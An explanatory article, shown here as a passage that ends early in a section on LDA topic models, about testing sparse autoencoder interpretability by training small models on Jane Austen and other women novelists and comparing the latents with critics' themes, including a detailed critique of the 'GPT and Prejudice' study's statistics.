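# Using closed literary corpora with known themes to validate interpretability methods

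## How sparse autoencoders are tested and what a closed literary corpus offers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits the internal activity of a language model into parts that people can try to name. Since 2023, researchers have used SAEs to look for concepts in language models as different as Arabic script and legal terminology. Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model contains, so researchers can't mark an SAE's findings right or wrong. One proposed workaround is to train a small model on a closed corpus, a fixed and complete body of text such as Jane Austen's novels, and then check whether the parts the SAE finds match the themes that readers and critics have long described in those books.

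### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies small open models including Pythia-70M, whose activation vectors each have 512 numbers. A person cannot tell from these numbers what information the model has extracted from the text.

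Many neurons, the single units of a network, do not seem to stand for one recognisable thing each, although researchers once hoped they would. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. A feature here means a property that the model itself represents.

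*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the effect in a network small enough to draw, which had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, one active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too. This interference stays low when features are rare, because they are seldom active together, and a space of many dimensions has an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions.

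Some researchers no longer accept this account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples of superposition. He estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of its neurons, counting each neuron's two poles separately, have one main function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same company, Goodfire, finds that neurons are sparse and can be described concisely. If they are right, SAEs solve a smaller problem than their developers believed. Researchers would still have to describe what each neuron stands for and would need a way to test whether the description is true.

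### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to work backwards from the activation vector to the features that make it up. It has a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the vector has entries, and it rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. One unit of this dictionary is a latent. (Some papers call it a neuron or a feature, which invites confusion, since a latent may or may not capture a feature of the model.) In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, the encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of latent values c, and the decoder turns c back into an approximation x̂:

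c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix M is one direction, of length 1. The vector b holds an adjustment for each latent, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training looks for the M and b that give the lowest average loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the sum of the latent values multiplied by a constant α, penalizes using many latents or large values.

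Suppose a model's activation vectors have only two entries, and a dictionary has three latents. The first latent has the direction (1, 0), which is the model's feature for marriage. The second has (0, 1), the feature for money. The third has (0.6, 0.8), which lies between them. For a sentence with the activation vector (3, 4), multiplying by M gives the scores 3, 4 and 5. If b is (−3, −4, 0), the latent values are (0, 0, 5), and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction. With α at 0.1, the loss is 0.5. If b is (0, 0, −5) instead, the latent values are (3, 4, 0) and the reconstruction is again perfect, but the loss is 0.7. The loss on this sentence is therefore lower with a single blended latent, even though the model represents marriage and money separately.

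In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a top-k encoder, which keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. Training then uses reconstruction error alone. With k = 1 and no adjustments, the encoder keeps the score of 5 in the example above and discards the other two. This change lets researchers choose the number of active latents directly, and it avoids the penalty's effect of shrinking every latent value towards zero.

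### Judging a dictionary without an answer key

Cunningham and colleagues describe the directions they want to find as "unknown, ground truth network features". The training loss has no term for these features, so researchers judge SAEs by proxy measures. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single satisfactory measure for some time but did not find one.

The most obvious way to test an SAE is to measure how accurately it reconstructs a model's activations. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, then replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions. With this substitution, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. But they also point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by giving each one its own latent, which would explain nothing.

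Readable labels are another stand-in. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active, writes a description, and then uses it to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the labels for the first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, a label about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no label.

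Researchers can also draw up a list of concepts in advance and look for latents that match them. Gao and colleagues collected 61 datasets of yes-or-no questions about texts and searched for the single latent that best predicted the answers in each. This takes little compute, but they acknowledge that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A literary test works in much the same way, with critics supplying the list.

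In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from *SAEBench* (2025), the field's standard test suite. Chanin advises against using two of them because, at one setting, both scores fell as training went on, so an untrained SAE scored better than a trained one. Part of the audit compared scores with the ground truth, which was possible only on synthetic activations built from a known dictionary. That comparison could not include automatic labelling, because synthetic features are directions with no meaning in any language, so no label can describe them correctly. A literary corpus might help fill this gap, since it is real language about which people already hold detailed opinions.

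The gap also affects methods other than SAEs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the dictionary with a model trained to describe each activation in ordinary prose, but the training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward a faithful description. Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much of the early work on SAEs, has shifted its effort from fully reverse-engineering models towards nearer-term safety work, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). An outside check on labels would be useful for both kinds of work.

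### Four claims about SAEs

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates four claims that people might mean by "the SAE works", each of which needs its own evidence. A literary test is much more informative about some of these claims than others.

| Claim | What it asserts | What a literary test could add |
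|---|---|---|
| Recoverability | The SAE finds the target structure, where somebody has specified that structure | Something, indirectly: critics specify themes in the text, and the model's features may differ |
| Semantic interpretability | A description of a latent predicts when the latent is active and when it is not | Most: readers can sort passages by theme and test the description on them |
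| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation identifies computations that the model actually uses | Nothing without further experiments that alter activations and watch the output |
| Behavioural utility | The SAE helps with a stated task | Little, unless the task is itself literary, such as finding passages on a theme |

For semantic interpretability, Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weakly supported when it rests on a few chosen examples that activate the latent. Support is stronger when the label predicts activation on unseen passages, and stronger still when those passages include hard negatives, which resemble the target but lack the labelled concept. Novels contain many hard negatives. For example, a latent for marrying for money should not activate when characters marry for love or when a character loses money at cards.

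Matching a latent to a critic's theme shows that the latent corresponds to the text, but it cannot establish mechanistic faithfulness, because the model may not use that latent. Bricken and colleagues recognized this problem early. An SAE trains on activations, which carry the structure of the text that produced them, so a latent could in theory reflect the training data without playing any part in the model's computation. They addressed this concern for their own latents by removing them and measuring the effect on the model's next-word predictions.

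### The literary proposal

Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small model from scratch on 37 novels by ten women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including Austen, and then trained SAEs on its activations. They chose these novelists because their books share concerns, including gender, marriage, class and morality. They wanted to use the SAE to study the training data. An SAE that shows which themes a model has absorbed could help to audit training sets that are too large to read. Validation instead uses what people know about the books to judge the SAE. The same comparison cannot serve both purposes, because anyone who relies on the SAE to reveal the themes has no independent account of them to check it against.

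The corpus has about 7.6 million tokens, so a determined reader could read all of it, which nobody could do with the web crawls used to train commercial models. Complete access also makes it possible to show that something is absent, which is otherwise very hard. Austen's novels contain no aircraft, so if an SAE on an Austen-only model yields a latent labeled "aviation", the label is wrong. The error probably comes from the large language model that wrote the label, since it was trained on much more than Austen. The corpus also has existing scholarship, and critics settled on most of their themes long before anybody trained a language model, so they cannot have tailored them to suit an SAE.

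There is some theoretical reason to expect themes in a dictionary at all. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, derive the SAE's training objective from a statistical model of topics and conclude that its latents are thematic components. Even so, a good deal has to go right between a theme in a novel and a correctly labelled latent:

1. The theme is in the text.
2. The model learns the theme.
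3. The dictionary recovers what the model learned.
4. The label names what the dictionary recovered.

Marriage for money is among the least disputable themes in Austen's novels. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Charlotte Lucas accepts the tedious Mr Collins for a comfortable home, and Mr Wickham starts courting Miss King after she inherits ten thousand pounds. Even with a theme this clear, any one of the four steps can fail while the other three hold.

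Part of what critics mean by the theme lies outside the novels. Critics know that English law gave a husband control of most of his wife's property, and roughly what income ten thousand pounds would bring. Austen's first readers knew this too, so she had little need to explain it, and a model trained only on the novels has no other source for such facts. The theme may also come from the plot as a whole rather than from any single passage. Charlotte's choice means what it does partly because Elizabeth Bennet has just refused the same man.

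A language model is trained to predict the next token, and a small model can do much of this using grammar, names and turns of phrase. It might learn only that "fortune" and "married" often appear near each other. It would then miss the theme in Charlotte's explanation of herself to Elizabeth, which mentions no sum of money. This is a real possibility, since Mahran and Simbeck report that their model reproduces the tone and sentence structure of the period but drifts and contradicts itself in longer passages.

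Even if the model has a feature for marriage for money, an SAE may not recover it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that an SAE of suitable sparsity recovers the most prevalent features in its training data first and rarer ones as the dictionary grows. In their tests on two large embedding models (models that turn a whole text into one vector), about 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of some 4,000 latents had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. These models are very different from a small network trained on novels, but if the principle carries over, a theme confined to a few scenes may be too rare for the dictionary to include.

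Peng and colleagues also note that no SAE can separate two features that always occur together. Their example is a person who sees the same tree beside the same pavement every day and could use one word for both until a tree appears alone. The blended latent in the numerical example is like that single word. A researcher could add text to an ordinary training set in which money and marriage appear separately, but nothing can be added to a closed corpus, so an SAE trained only on the novels cannot separate themes that always coincide in them. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two further failures. A concept may split across several latents, none of which resembles the whole, or a specialised latent may absorb a general one. For example, a latent for Mr Collins could represent the marriage theme whenever he is present, while the latent for the theme itself is zero.

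A latent may track the theme faithfully and still get the wrong label. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every "stop" gets a high score, because the scoring method rewards covering true cases far more than it penalises false ones. In the same way, a latent for marriage for money could be labelled "marriage". A label can just as easily be too specific. A labelling model familiar with Austen may recognise the sentences that activate a latent for the bare word "fortune" and label it "marrying for money".

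Most of these failures look the same to the researcher, who searches the labels for the theme of marriage for money and does not find it. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an unsuccessful search leaves the representation, the dictionary, the training data and the encoding procedure as possible causes. If each step succeeded for 80 per cent of themes, independently of the others, only 41 per cent of themes would be correctly matched (0.8⁴), and a researcher who blamed the SAE for every miss would badly underrate it. A match is not conclusive either. In the case of the "fortune" latent, a failure to recover the theme and a wrong label together produce the expected answer.

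### Ground truth and reference standards

Ground truth is an answer that is certain because the data were generated from it. Synthetic benchmarks have ground truth because their builders choose the feature directions, generate activations from them, and can count how many an SAE recovers. A reference standard is the best outside judgement available when no such answer exists. Medical researchers use the term this way, for example when they compare a new scan with an experienced pathologist's opinion.

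Literary criticism is a reference standard, but it is not ground truth. Critics can be wrong, and they can disagree without any of them being wrong. A more serious problem is that critics judge the novels, whereas an SAE is supposed to describe a model of the novels. Even unanimous agreement among critics would settle only whether the theme is in the text, leaving the other three steps open.

Disagreement between readers still affects the scoring. If two careful readers agree on only 70 per cent of passages, a latent that matches one reader's judgements on 70 per cent does so as often as the other reader, and nobody can tell how much of the remaining 30 per cent is the latent's error.

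## Models trained on Jane Austen and her contemporaries

Mahran and Simbeck posted the first version of their study on 24 September 2025 and replaced it nine days later. The replacement kept the title and the general method but changed the corpus, the model and the test prompts, so it amounts to a second experiment. The first version used only works by Austen, while the second used six of her novels and 31 by nine other women, from Frances Burney to George Eliot.

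| | Austen version | Ten-author version |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Seven works by Austen | 37 novels by ten women |
| Tokens | 935,517 | About 7.6 million |
| Layers in the model | 12 | 8 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 90.55 | 60.4 |
| SAEs | On layers 6 and 12 | On all eight layers |
| Test material | 318 sentences | 665 short prompts |
| Most connected concept | Male, in the last layer | Female, across the layers |

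The paper is still a preprint. Its listing, last revised in November 2025, is marked "draft version, subject to revision", and no replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. The ten-author version reports results for every layer, so readers can check the arithmetic behind its conclusions.

### Training the ten-author model

Mahran and Simbeck took the novels from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright books, removed prefaces and footnotes, and standardised the spelling. Marriage and family are very prominent in the books they chose. The only Susan Ferrier novel is *Marriage*, and Mary Shelley is represented by *Lodore*, the story of an aristocratic family, rather than *Frankenstein*. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, comes from outside the corpus and was built by OpenAI for GPT-2. It determines which strings of letters count as one unit but gives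 the model no information about what they mean.

According to the *GPT & Prejudice* model page, the finished model has about 124 million parameters and can take in 256 tokens at a time, less than a page of a printed novel. The scene in which Elizabeth refuses Mr Collins and the scene in which Charlotte explains why she accepted him therefore never appear together in its input. Any information it has about how the two scenes are connected must be stored in its parameters.

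A perplexity of 60 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely ones. The ten-author model scored 60.4 on text held back from training. The paper also reports a validation loss of 3.8, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 45, and does not explain the difference. Perplexity was only a fifth higher, at 72.4, on three novels by women outside the corpus (Harriet Martineau, Julia Kavanagh and Mary Brunton), so most of what the model learned probably applies to the period's fiction in general rather than to these 37 plots.

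Mahran and Simbeck compare these figures with published ones, such as a perplexity of 29.41 for the smallest GPT-2 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, but they warn that these are not direct baselines. Perplexity depends heavily on the text and the tokenizer. A sample of the model's writing is more informative. In the sample they print, a woman tells someone not to go to church, then adds, "I hope you will not be able to stay with me". The grammar and style are right, but the remark makes no sense. They argue that this does not matter for their purpose, since they want to know what the model absorbed from its data and don't need it to write well.

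### The dictionaries and the prompts

Mahran and Simbeck trained a top-k SAE for each of the eight layers, keeping the 50 most active latents for each sample. They gave deeper layers larger dictionaries because they expected those layers to hold more abstract and more tangled information. The dictionaries have 2,688 latents in layers 1 and 2, 3,584 in layers 3 to 5, and 4,480 in layers 6 to 8. They trained the SAEs on the model's activations for sentences of five to sixty words from the novels.

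They judged the SAEs by squared reconstruction error and by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the reconstruction points in the same direction as the original vector. The similarity peaks at 0.897 in layer 4 and ends at 0.828 in layer 8. Their table gives 0.705 for layer 1, although they write that the similarity stays above 0.80 throughout. They did not run the test that Gao and colleagues ran on GPT-4, which puts the reconstructions back into the model and measures how much its predictions worsen, so nobody knows how much of the information the model uses these SAEs preserve.

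To find out what the latents stand for, the researchers wrote 665 short prompts and labelled each with whichever of eleven concepts applied: female, male, family, marriage, wealth, emotion, love, scandal, duty, class and society. For example, they labelled "The girl" as female, and "His wife" as marriage, female and male.

Two-word prompts such as "His wife" are a weak test of themes. Critics use "theme" to mean something a text is about beyond its individual words, and "His wife" conveys almost nothing beyond them. A latent that responds to the word "wife" wherever it occurs would pass as a marriage detector. The prompts are also shorter than any sentence the SAEs trained on, so the latents may behave differently on them than on the novels. The Austen version was better in this respect because it used sentences.

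### From a latent to a concept

Mahran and Simbeck, who call latents "neurons", began with a filter. They kept a latent if its activation exceeded 5.0 and if it fired on at least 5 and at most 150 of the 665 prompts. This was meant to remove latents that are nearly always silent and latents that respond to almost anything. For each remaining latent and each concept, they then compared two firing rates:

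ΔP = P(fire | concept present) − P(fire | concept absent)

If a latent fires on 30 per cent of the marriage prompts and 5 per cent of the others, its ΔP for marriage is 0.25. They discarded every pairing with a ΔP of zero or less and ranked the remaining concepts by average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 1 for how well the latent's activation ranks prompts with the concept above prompts without it. The concept with the highest AP became the latent's primary concept. The runner-up became its secondary concept if it was strong enough. A further score, polarity, expresses the gap between them:

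polarity = (AP of primary − AP of secondary) / AP of primary

(The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) A latent with one clear concept has a polarity near 1, and a latent that fits two concepts about equally well has a polarity near 0. For example, the second-best latent in the study has an AP of 0.67 for male and a polarity of 0.63, so its AP for its secondary concept, family, is about 0.25.

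The paper also sorts latents into "dominant", "two-strong" and "leaning", but the cut-offs overlap. A latent whose secondary AP is 70 per cent of its primary AP meets the definitions of both "dominant" and "two-strong".

This procedure sets no minimum AP for a primary concept, and requiring a positive ΔP rules out few latents. A latent that fires at random has a roughly even chance of a positive ΔP for each concept. If the eleven concepts were independent, it would have no positive ΔP only about once in 2,000 times. Nearly every latent that passes the filter is therefore assigned a primary concept, including any that actually respond to commas. Mahran and Simbeck propose using the same pipeline to audit hiring and healthcare data, where a rule that nearly always finds an association could produce false findings of bias.

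### Results by layer and by concept

The number of mapped latents rises steeply with depth. The shares in this table are calculated from the published counts and dictionary sizes.

| Layer | Latents in dictionary | Mapped | Share mapped | Mean AP | Mean polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,688 | 4 | 0.1% | 0.223 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 2,688 | 9 | 0.3% | 0.265 | 0.407 |
| 3 | 3,584 | 20 | 0.6% | 0.244 | 0.328 |
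| 4 | 3,584 | 34 | 0.9% | 0.247 | 0.266 |
| 5 | 3,584 | 62 | 1.7% | 0.238 | 0.268 |
| 6 | 4,480 | 105 | 2.3% | 0.228 | 0.239 |
| 7 | 4,480 | 147 | 3.3% | 0.223 | 0.220 |
| 8 | 4,480 | 142 | 3.2% | 0.222 | 0.230 |

The mean AP here covers all pairings of a latent with a concept. The label in the paper's caption, "mean primary AP", cannot be right, because the primary scores in the table below already add up to more than the total these layer means imply for all the latents.

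Mahran and Simbeck interpret these figures as a progression from a few relatively pure detectors in the early layers to many more that mix several concepts in later ones. Layer 2 fits this pattern, with the highest polarity of any layer (0.407), although that figure is based on only nine latents. Layer 1 is an exception because its four latents have the lowest polarity in the model.

| Primary concept | Latents | Of these, with no secondary concept | Mean polarity | Mean primary AP |
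|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 121 | 10 | 0.265 | 0.304 |
| Marriage | 80 | 7 | 0.283 | 0.274 |
| Society | 77 | 2 | 0.293 | 0.309 |
| Family | 77 | – | 0.138 | 0.274 |
| Male | 74 | 6 | 0.302 | 0.309 |
| Wealth | 22 | – | 0.112 | 0.216 |

The other five concepts share the remaining 72 latents, and scandal has only one. The best latent, in layer 6, detects male with an AP of 0.74 and has no secondary concept. Of the seven best latents, six detect male and one detects family.

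Mahran and Simbeck drew a network of concepts for each layer, linking two concepts when they share a latent. In layer 1 the few links centre on female. By layer 4 there are 16 linked pairs, mostly among female, male, family and marriage. In layer 8 almost all the concepts are linked, and marriage has become the bridge from the family group to society and wealth. The link between marriage and love is weak throughout.

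They find all of this consistent with literary scholarship. They relate the links among marriage, wealth and society to the economic side of marriage in the novels, citing Charlotte Lucas's defence of her engagement as one example. They explain the weak link with love by the period's view of marriage as a rational arrangement. But that link could also be weak because few latents have love as their primary concept, so love could hardly have strong links with anything.

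The networks also grow denser because a layer with more mapped latents will look more entangled, whatever the latents represent. Eleven concepts make 55 possible pairs. If each of layer 8's 142 mapped latents were assigned a pair at random, they would cover about 51 of the pairs, and layer 4's 34 latents would cover about 25. Layer 1's network has at most four links, too few to support the conclusion that gender "anchors the earliest structure".

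### How good is an average precision of 0.23?

An AP of 0.23 sounds poor, and an AP of 0.74 sounds good, but neither means much without the score that a latent would get by chance. To calculate AP, a researcher goes down the prompts in order of the latent's activation, from highest to lowest. Precision P is the share of prompts so far that have the concept, and recall R is the share of the concept's prompts found so far. AP adds up the precision at each step, weighted by the increase in recall:

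AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

A random ranking of the prompts has an AP about equal to the concept's share of them, because the concept appears at about its overall rate throughout the ranking. If a concept covers 18 per cent of the prompts, a random ranking scores about 0.18.

The figure of 18 per cent is a reasonable guess. Mahran and Simbeck describe the prompts as balanced across the eleven concepts but do not say how many prompts each concept has. If every prompt had one label, each concept would cover 9 per cent of the prompts. With two labels per prompt, the average of "The girl" and "His wife", each would cover 18 per cent, and with three, 27 per cent.

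Suppose, then, that 120 of the 665 prompts are about marriage, and that a latent fires equally strongly on 20 prompts, of which 10 are about marriage. Those 20 come first, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 10/120, or 0.083. The other 645 prompts tie at zero, so they all come in at the second step, which takes recall to 1 and precision down to 0.18. The AP is 0.083 × 0.5 + 0.917 × 0.18, or about 0.21. The same calculation gives these scores for other latents:

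| Prompts on which the latent fires | Of these, prompts with the concept | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, at random | 18% | 0.18 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.29 |
| 150 | 60 | 0.29 |
| 82 | 82 | 0.74 |

The layer means of 0.22 to 0.27 are thus not far above chance, and even this margin is partly due to selection, because Mahran and Simbeck had already discarded the pairings with a negative ΔP. The six primary concepts in the table average higher, at about 0.29. A ΔP of that size could describe a latent that fires on 16 prompts and is right every time, or one that fires on 150 and is wrong on 90 of them. The first would be excellent at detecting something narrow, such as the word "bride", while the second would be of little use. The two firing rates used to calculate ΔP would distinguish these cases, but the paper doesn't report them for individual latents.

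To reach an AP of 0.74 under these assumptions, however, the best latent would have to pick out at least 82 of the 120 male prompts, which chance cannot explain. But it may only be detecting masculine words, since many prompts about men presumably contain "he", "his" or "Mr", and a latent for such words would do very well on them.

The chance level probably differs between concepts too. One latent in layer 3 has an AP of 0.59 for male, with love as its secondary concept and a polarity of 0.75, so its AP for love is about 0.15. Its ΔP for love was positive, so it presumably ranked love prompts no worse than chance, which means love probably covers no more than about 15 per cent of the prompts. If female covered 25 per cent of the prompts and wealth 12 per cent, female's mean of 0.304 would be closer to chance than wealth's 0.216. Mahran and Simbeck's ranking of concepts, with gender and society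 at the top and wealth near the bottom, could therefore change after adjusting for how common each label is. Making that adjustment requires only a count of the labels in their released prompts. A researcher could also shuffle the labels among the prompts a few thousand times and score the same latents each time.

The networks are based on the weakest scores. In layer 8, the average gap between primary and secondary AP is 0.068 and the average polarity is 0.230, which implies a primary AP of roughly 0.30 and a secondary AP of roughly 0.23. Each link in the layer's network depends on the secondary association being real.

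### The 523 mapped latents

The eight dictionaries contain 29,568 latents, and 523 of them, or 1.8 per cent, appear in the results. This percentage isn't a success rate, because the other 29,045 may include excellent latents for things that the eleven concepts leave out, such as weather, letters, clergymen or the ends of sentences. The list of concepts would have to cover the corpus much more fully before an unmapped latent could count against an SAE.

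It is also unclear why so many latents were removed. With 50 latents active per sample, an average latent in the largest dictionaries would fire on about 7 of the 665 prompts, within the permitted range of 5 to 150. Either a small number of latents do most of the firing and the rest are nearly dead, or the activation threshold of 5.0 excluded most of them. The paper gives no figures to show which.

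The threshold may also account for some of the rise with depth, because it is the same in every layer while the size of the activations varies. When a reconstruction minimises squared error, the error is approximately the original vector's squared size times (1 − cosine similarity²). Applied to the published figures, this formula makes a typical activation in layer 8 four to five times as large as one in layer 1. Latent values tend to grow with the vectors they reconstruct, so more of them will pass 5.0 in the later layers even if those layers represent no more concepts. Setting the threshold relative to each layer's typical activation would remove this problem.

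The 523 latents are also not separate discoveries. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to its input, so information in layer 2 is usually still there in layer 7, where another SAE can find it again. The six male latents among the top seven come from layers 2 to 7, one from each, so they may well be a single feature counted six times.

Two of these six, in layers 3 and 4, have the same number, 2130. If the two SAEs had unrelated starting points, the chance of matching latents being in the same position would be only one in 3,584, so they most likely started training from the same random numbers. Mahran and Simbeck treat the persistence of gender, family and marriage across the layers as evidence of a stable structure in the corpus, but the architecture would make any feature useful to the model persist across layers, and a shared starting point makes the dictionaries even more alike.

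### Male at the centre, then female

In the Austen version, male is the most connected concept in the last layer. In the ten-author version, female is the hub, linked to nearly every major concept, while male has fewer links and purer detectors. Mahran and Simbeck explain both results by reference to the novels. For the ten-author version, they suggest that the books present the world from a woman's point of view and often treat men as objects of description, an explanation they call speculative.

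The idea is plausible from that version alone, but Austen's novels also take a woman's point of view, and the hub there was male. If the same kind of fiction can explain either result, a result that fits the fiction is not evidence that the SAE worked.

Mahran and Simbeck's second experiment differed from the first in several ways. Austen's work makes up at most about an eighth of the tokens in the larger corpus. The later model has fewer layers and a lower perplexity, and the second experiment used 665 short prompts instead of 318 sentences. Any of these changes could have moved the hub from male to female, and men may be more central to Austen than to the other nine authors. Running the ten-author pipeline on Austen's six novels alone would be an easy test of that last possibility. A male hub would mean the difference probably lies in the books, while a female hub would make the method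 the more likely cause.

Part of the contrast between male and female arises because female is the primary concept of 121 latents and male of 74, which gives female more opportunities to form links. The prompts add to the contrast, since most English words for family members and spouses are gendered, and one latent for "wife" is enough to connect female with marriage. The claim that male latents are purer has weaker support. Male dominates the list of best detectors and has a slightly higher mean polarity, but the share of latents with no secondary concept is 8 per cent for both (10 of 121 for female and 6 of 74 for male).

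### Whether the models had learned any themes

Both models probably learned little about the themes of their novels. A perplexity of 60 or 90 means that a model predicts much of the text poorly, but it doesn't show what the model failed to learn. The contradictions in the generated text are better evidence, because a model that is inconsistent about whether a speaker wants company is unlikely to have a clear representation of marrying for money.

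A language model would learn gender even from texts in which it was not a theme, because gender is so useful for predicting the next word. The novels refer back to "Mr Darcy" as "he" and to "her ladyship" as "she", and a model trained on sports reports or police records would need the same distinction. This may be why male and female produce the best detectors here, in which case the strength of those detectors has little to do with what the novelists thought about women's lives. Wealth, duty and class help much less with predicting the next word, and the SAEs found least for these concepts.

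*gpt2-austen*, a small model built for authorship research, was trained for 50 passes over seven of Austen's books, about a million tokens. It reached a training loss of 1.53, or a perplexity of about 4.6, compared with about 30 for the ten-author model on its own training text. A model can reach a perplexity this low on its training text by memorising sentences, so the lower figure does not show that *gpt2-austen* understood the books better.

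An experiment in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) is more relevant to themes. It trained a separate model on each author, then repeated the training with only the content words, such as nouns and verbs, left in. The content-word models still reliably learned author-specific patterns for six of eight authors, but they did significantly worse than models trained on the full texts. Small models can therefore learn an author's characteristic vocabulary, which is part of what makes up a theme, but it is hard to separate choice of subject from choice of words in such a test.

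*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on Polish texts from before 1918. The smallest has 107 million parameters, fewer than Mahran and Simbeck's. Given the prompt "The Jewish question in Galicia", it continued in the style of a newspaper column and produced a stock figure of the period's antisemitism, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. This is recognisably a theme, with a character and an accusation. The developers point out that their prompt named the topic, so the sample shows only that the model can produce such material when asked. Still, it suggests that a model of this size can learn a theme if it has enough text. The Polish corpus has 3.1 billion words, about 400 times the number of tokens in the 37 novels. A corpus small enough for critics to know thoroughly may also be too small for a model to learn the themes they find in it.

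Before training any SAE, Mahran and Simbeck could have checked whether the model links a suitor's income to the heroine's acceptance. For example, they could have written pairs of short scenes that differ only in his income and tested whether the model gives her acceptance a higher probability when he is rich. If income made no difference, there would be little point in looking for a latent that connects the two.

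### Comparisons still to be made

Neither version includes an untrained model with the same architecture. This comparison matters because a network with random weights still passes on information about which words are in its input, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that metrics can fail to separate such networks from trained ones. Some work on fiction does include a control of this kind. In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise references to time, space, causality and character from the activations of BERT, a general-purpose language model. It was right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a classifier given random vectors of matching variance. The random-vector result provides a baseline for judging the 94 per cent,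 and Mahran and Simbeck have no equivalent for their AP of 0.74.

The paper also reports no repeat runs with different random seeds. No training run took more than two hours on the hardware used, so it would have been feasible to train several models and several sets of SAEs and report how often female came out as the hub. Without these repeats, we can't tell whether the change from male to female is larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

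Mahran and Simbeck also don't compare their results with a plain word count. A researcher could list words for women, men, marriage and money, count how often they share a sentence in the 37 novels, and draw the same kind of graph without a neural network. If the result had the same links among gender, family and marriage, the SAEs would have added nothing to what was known about the novels. This would be a bigger problem for their aim of studying the corpus than for the use of novels to test SAEs. Agreement with the word counts would still show that the dictionaries preserve something from the text, but also that the test can be passed by capturing vocabulary alone.

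Mahran and Simbeck acknowledge that choosing eleven concepts in advance is a further limitation, since other categories such as religion or education might have given different results. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) trains SAEs with 82,944 latents on a model that writes books, and draws candidate labels from those books instead of a fixed list. But because a model wrote the books, there is no body of criticism to check the labels against.

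A topic model combines some of the advantages of both approaches. It finds groups of words that tend to occur together, needs no list of concepts, and can run on the same 37 novels that the critics have read. The comparison would be especially natural for an SAE, because Girrbach and Akata have built a system that describes each latent as a distribution over words, as topic models describe topics, and then merges the latents into as many topics as the user wants. With this system, Mahran and Simbeck's dictionaries could be compared on equal terms with an ordinary topic model, a method that has been used on nineteenth-century fiction for longer.

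## Comparison with topic models of fiction

The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan introduced in 2003. From a collection of documents, it produces a set of topics, each consisting of a probability for every word in the vocabulary. It also estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. The user chooses the number of topics but not their subjects. If LDA and an SAE found the same subjects in the same novels, how much this supported either method would depend on whether the topics are reliable and whether the two methods are independent.

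### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

LDA rests on a simplified account of how documents come into being:

1. Draw the document's topic proportions, θ, from a Dirichlet distribution, which yields sets of positive numbers that add up to 1.
2. Draw the document's length.
3. For each word position, draw a topic according to θ, then draw a word from that topic's probabilities.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and there are two topics, courtship and the navy. A passage that is 75 per cent courtship and 25 per cent navy then has the word probabilities in the bottom row:

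| | marriage | fortune | ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtship topic | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Navy topic | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Passage | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.175 |

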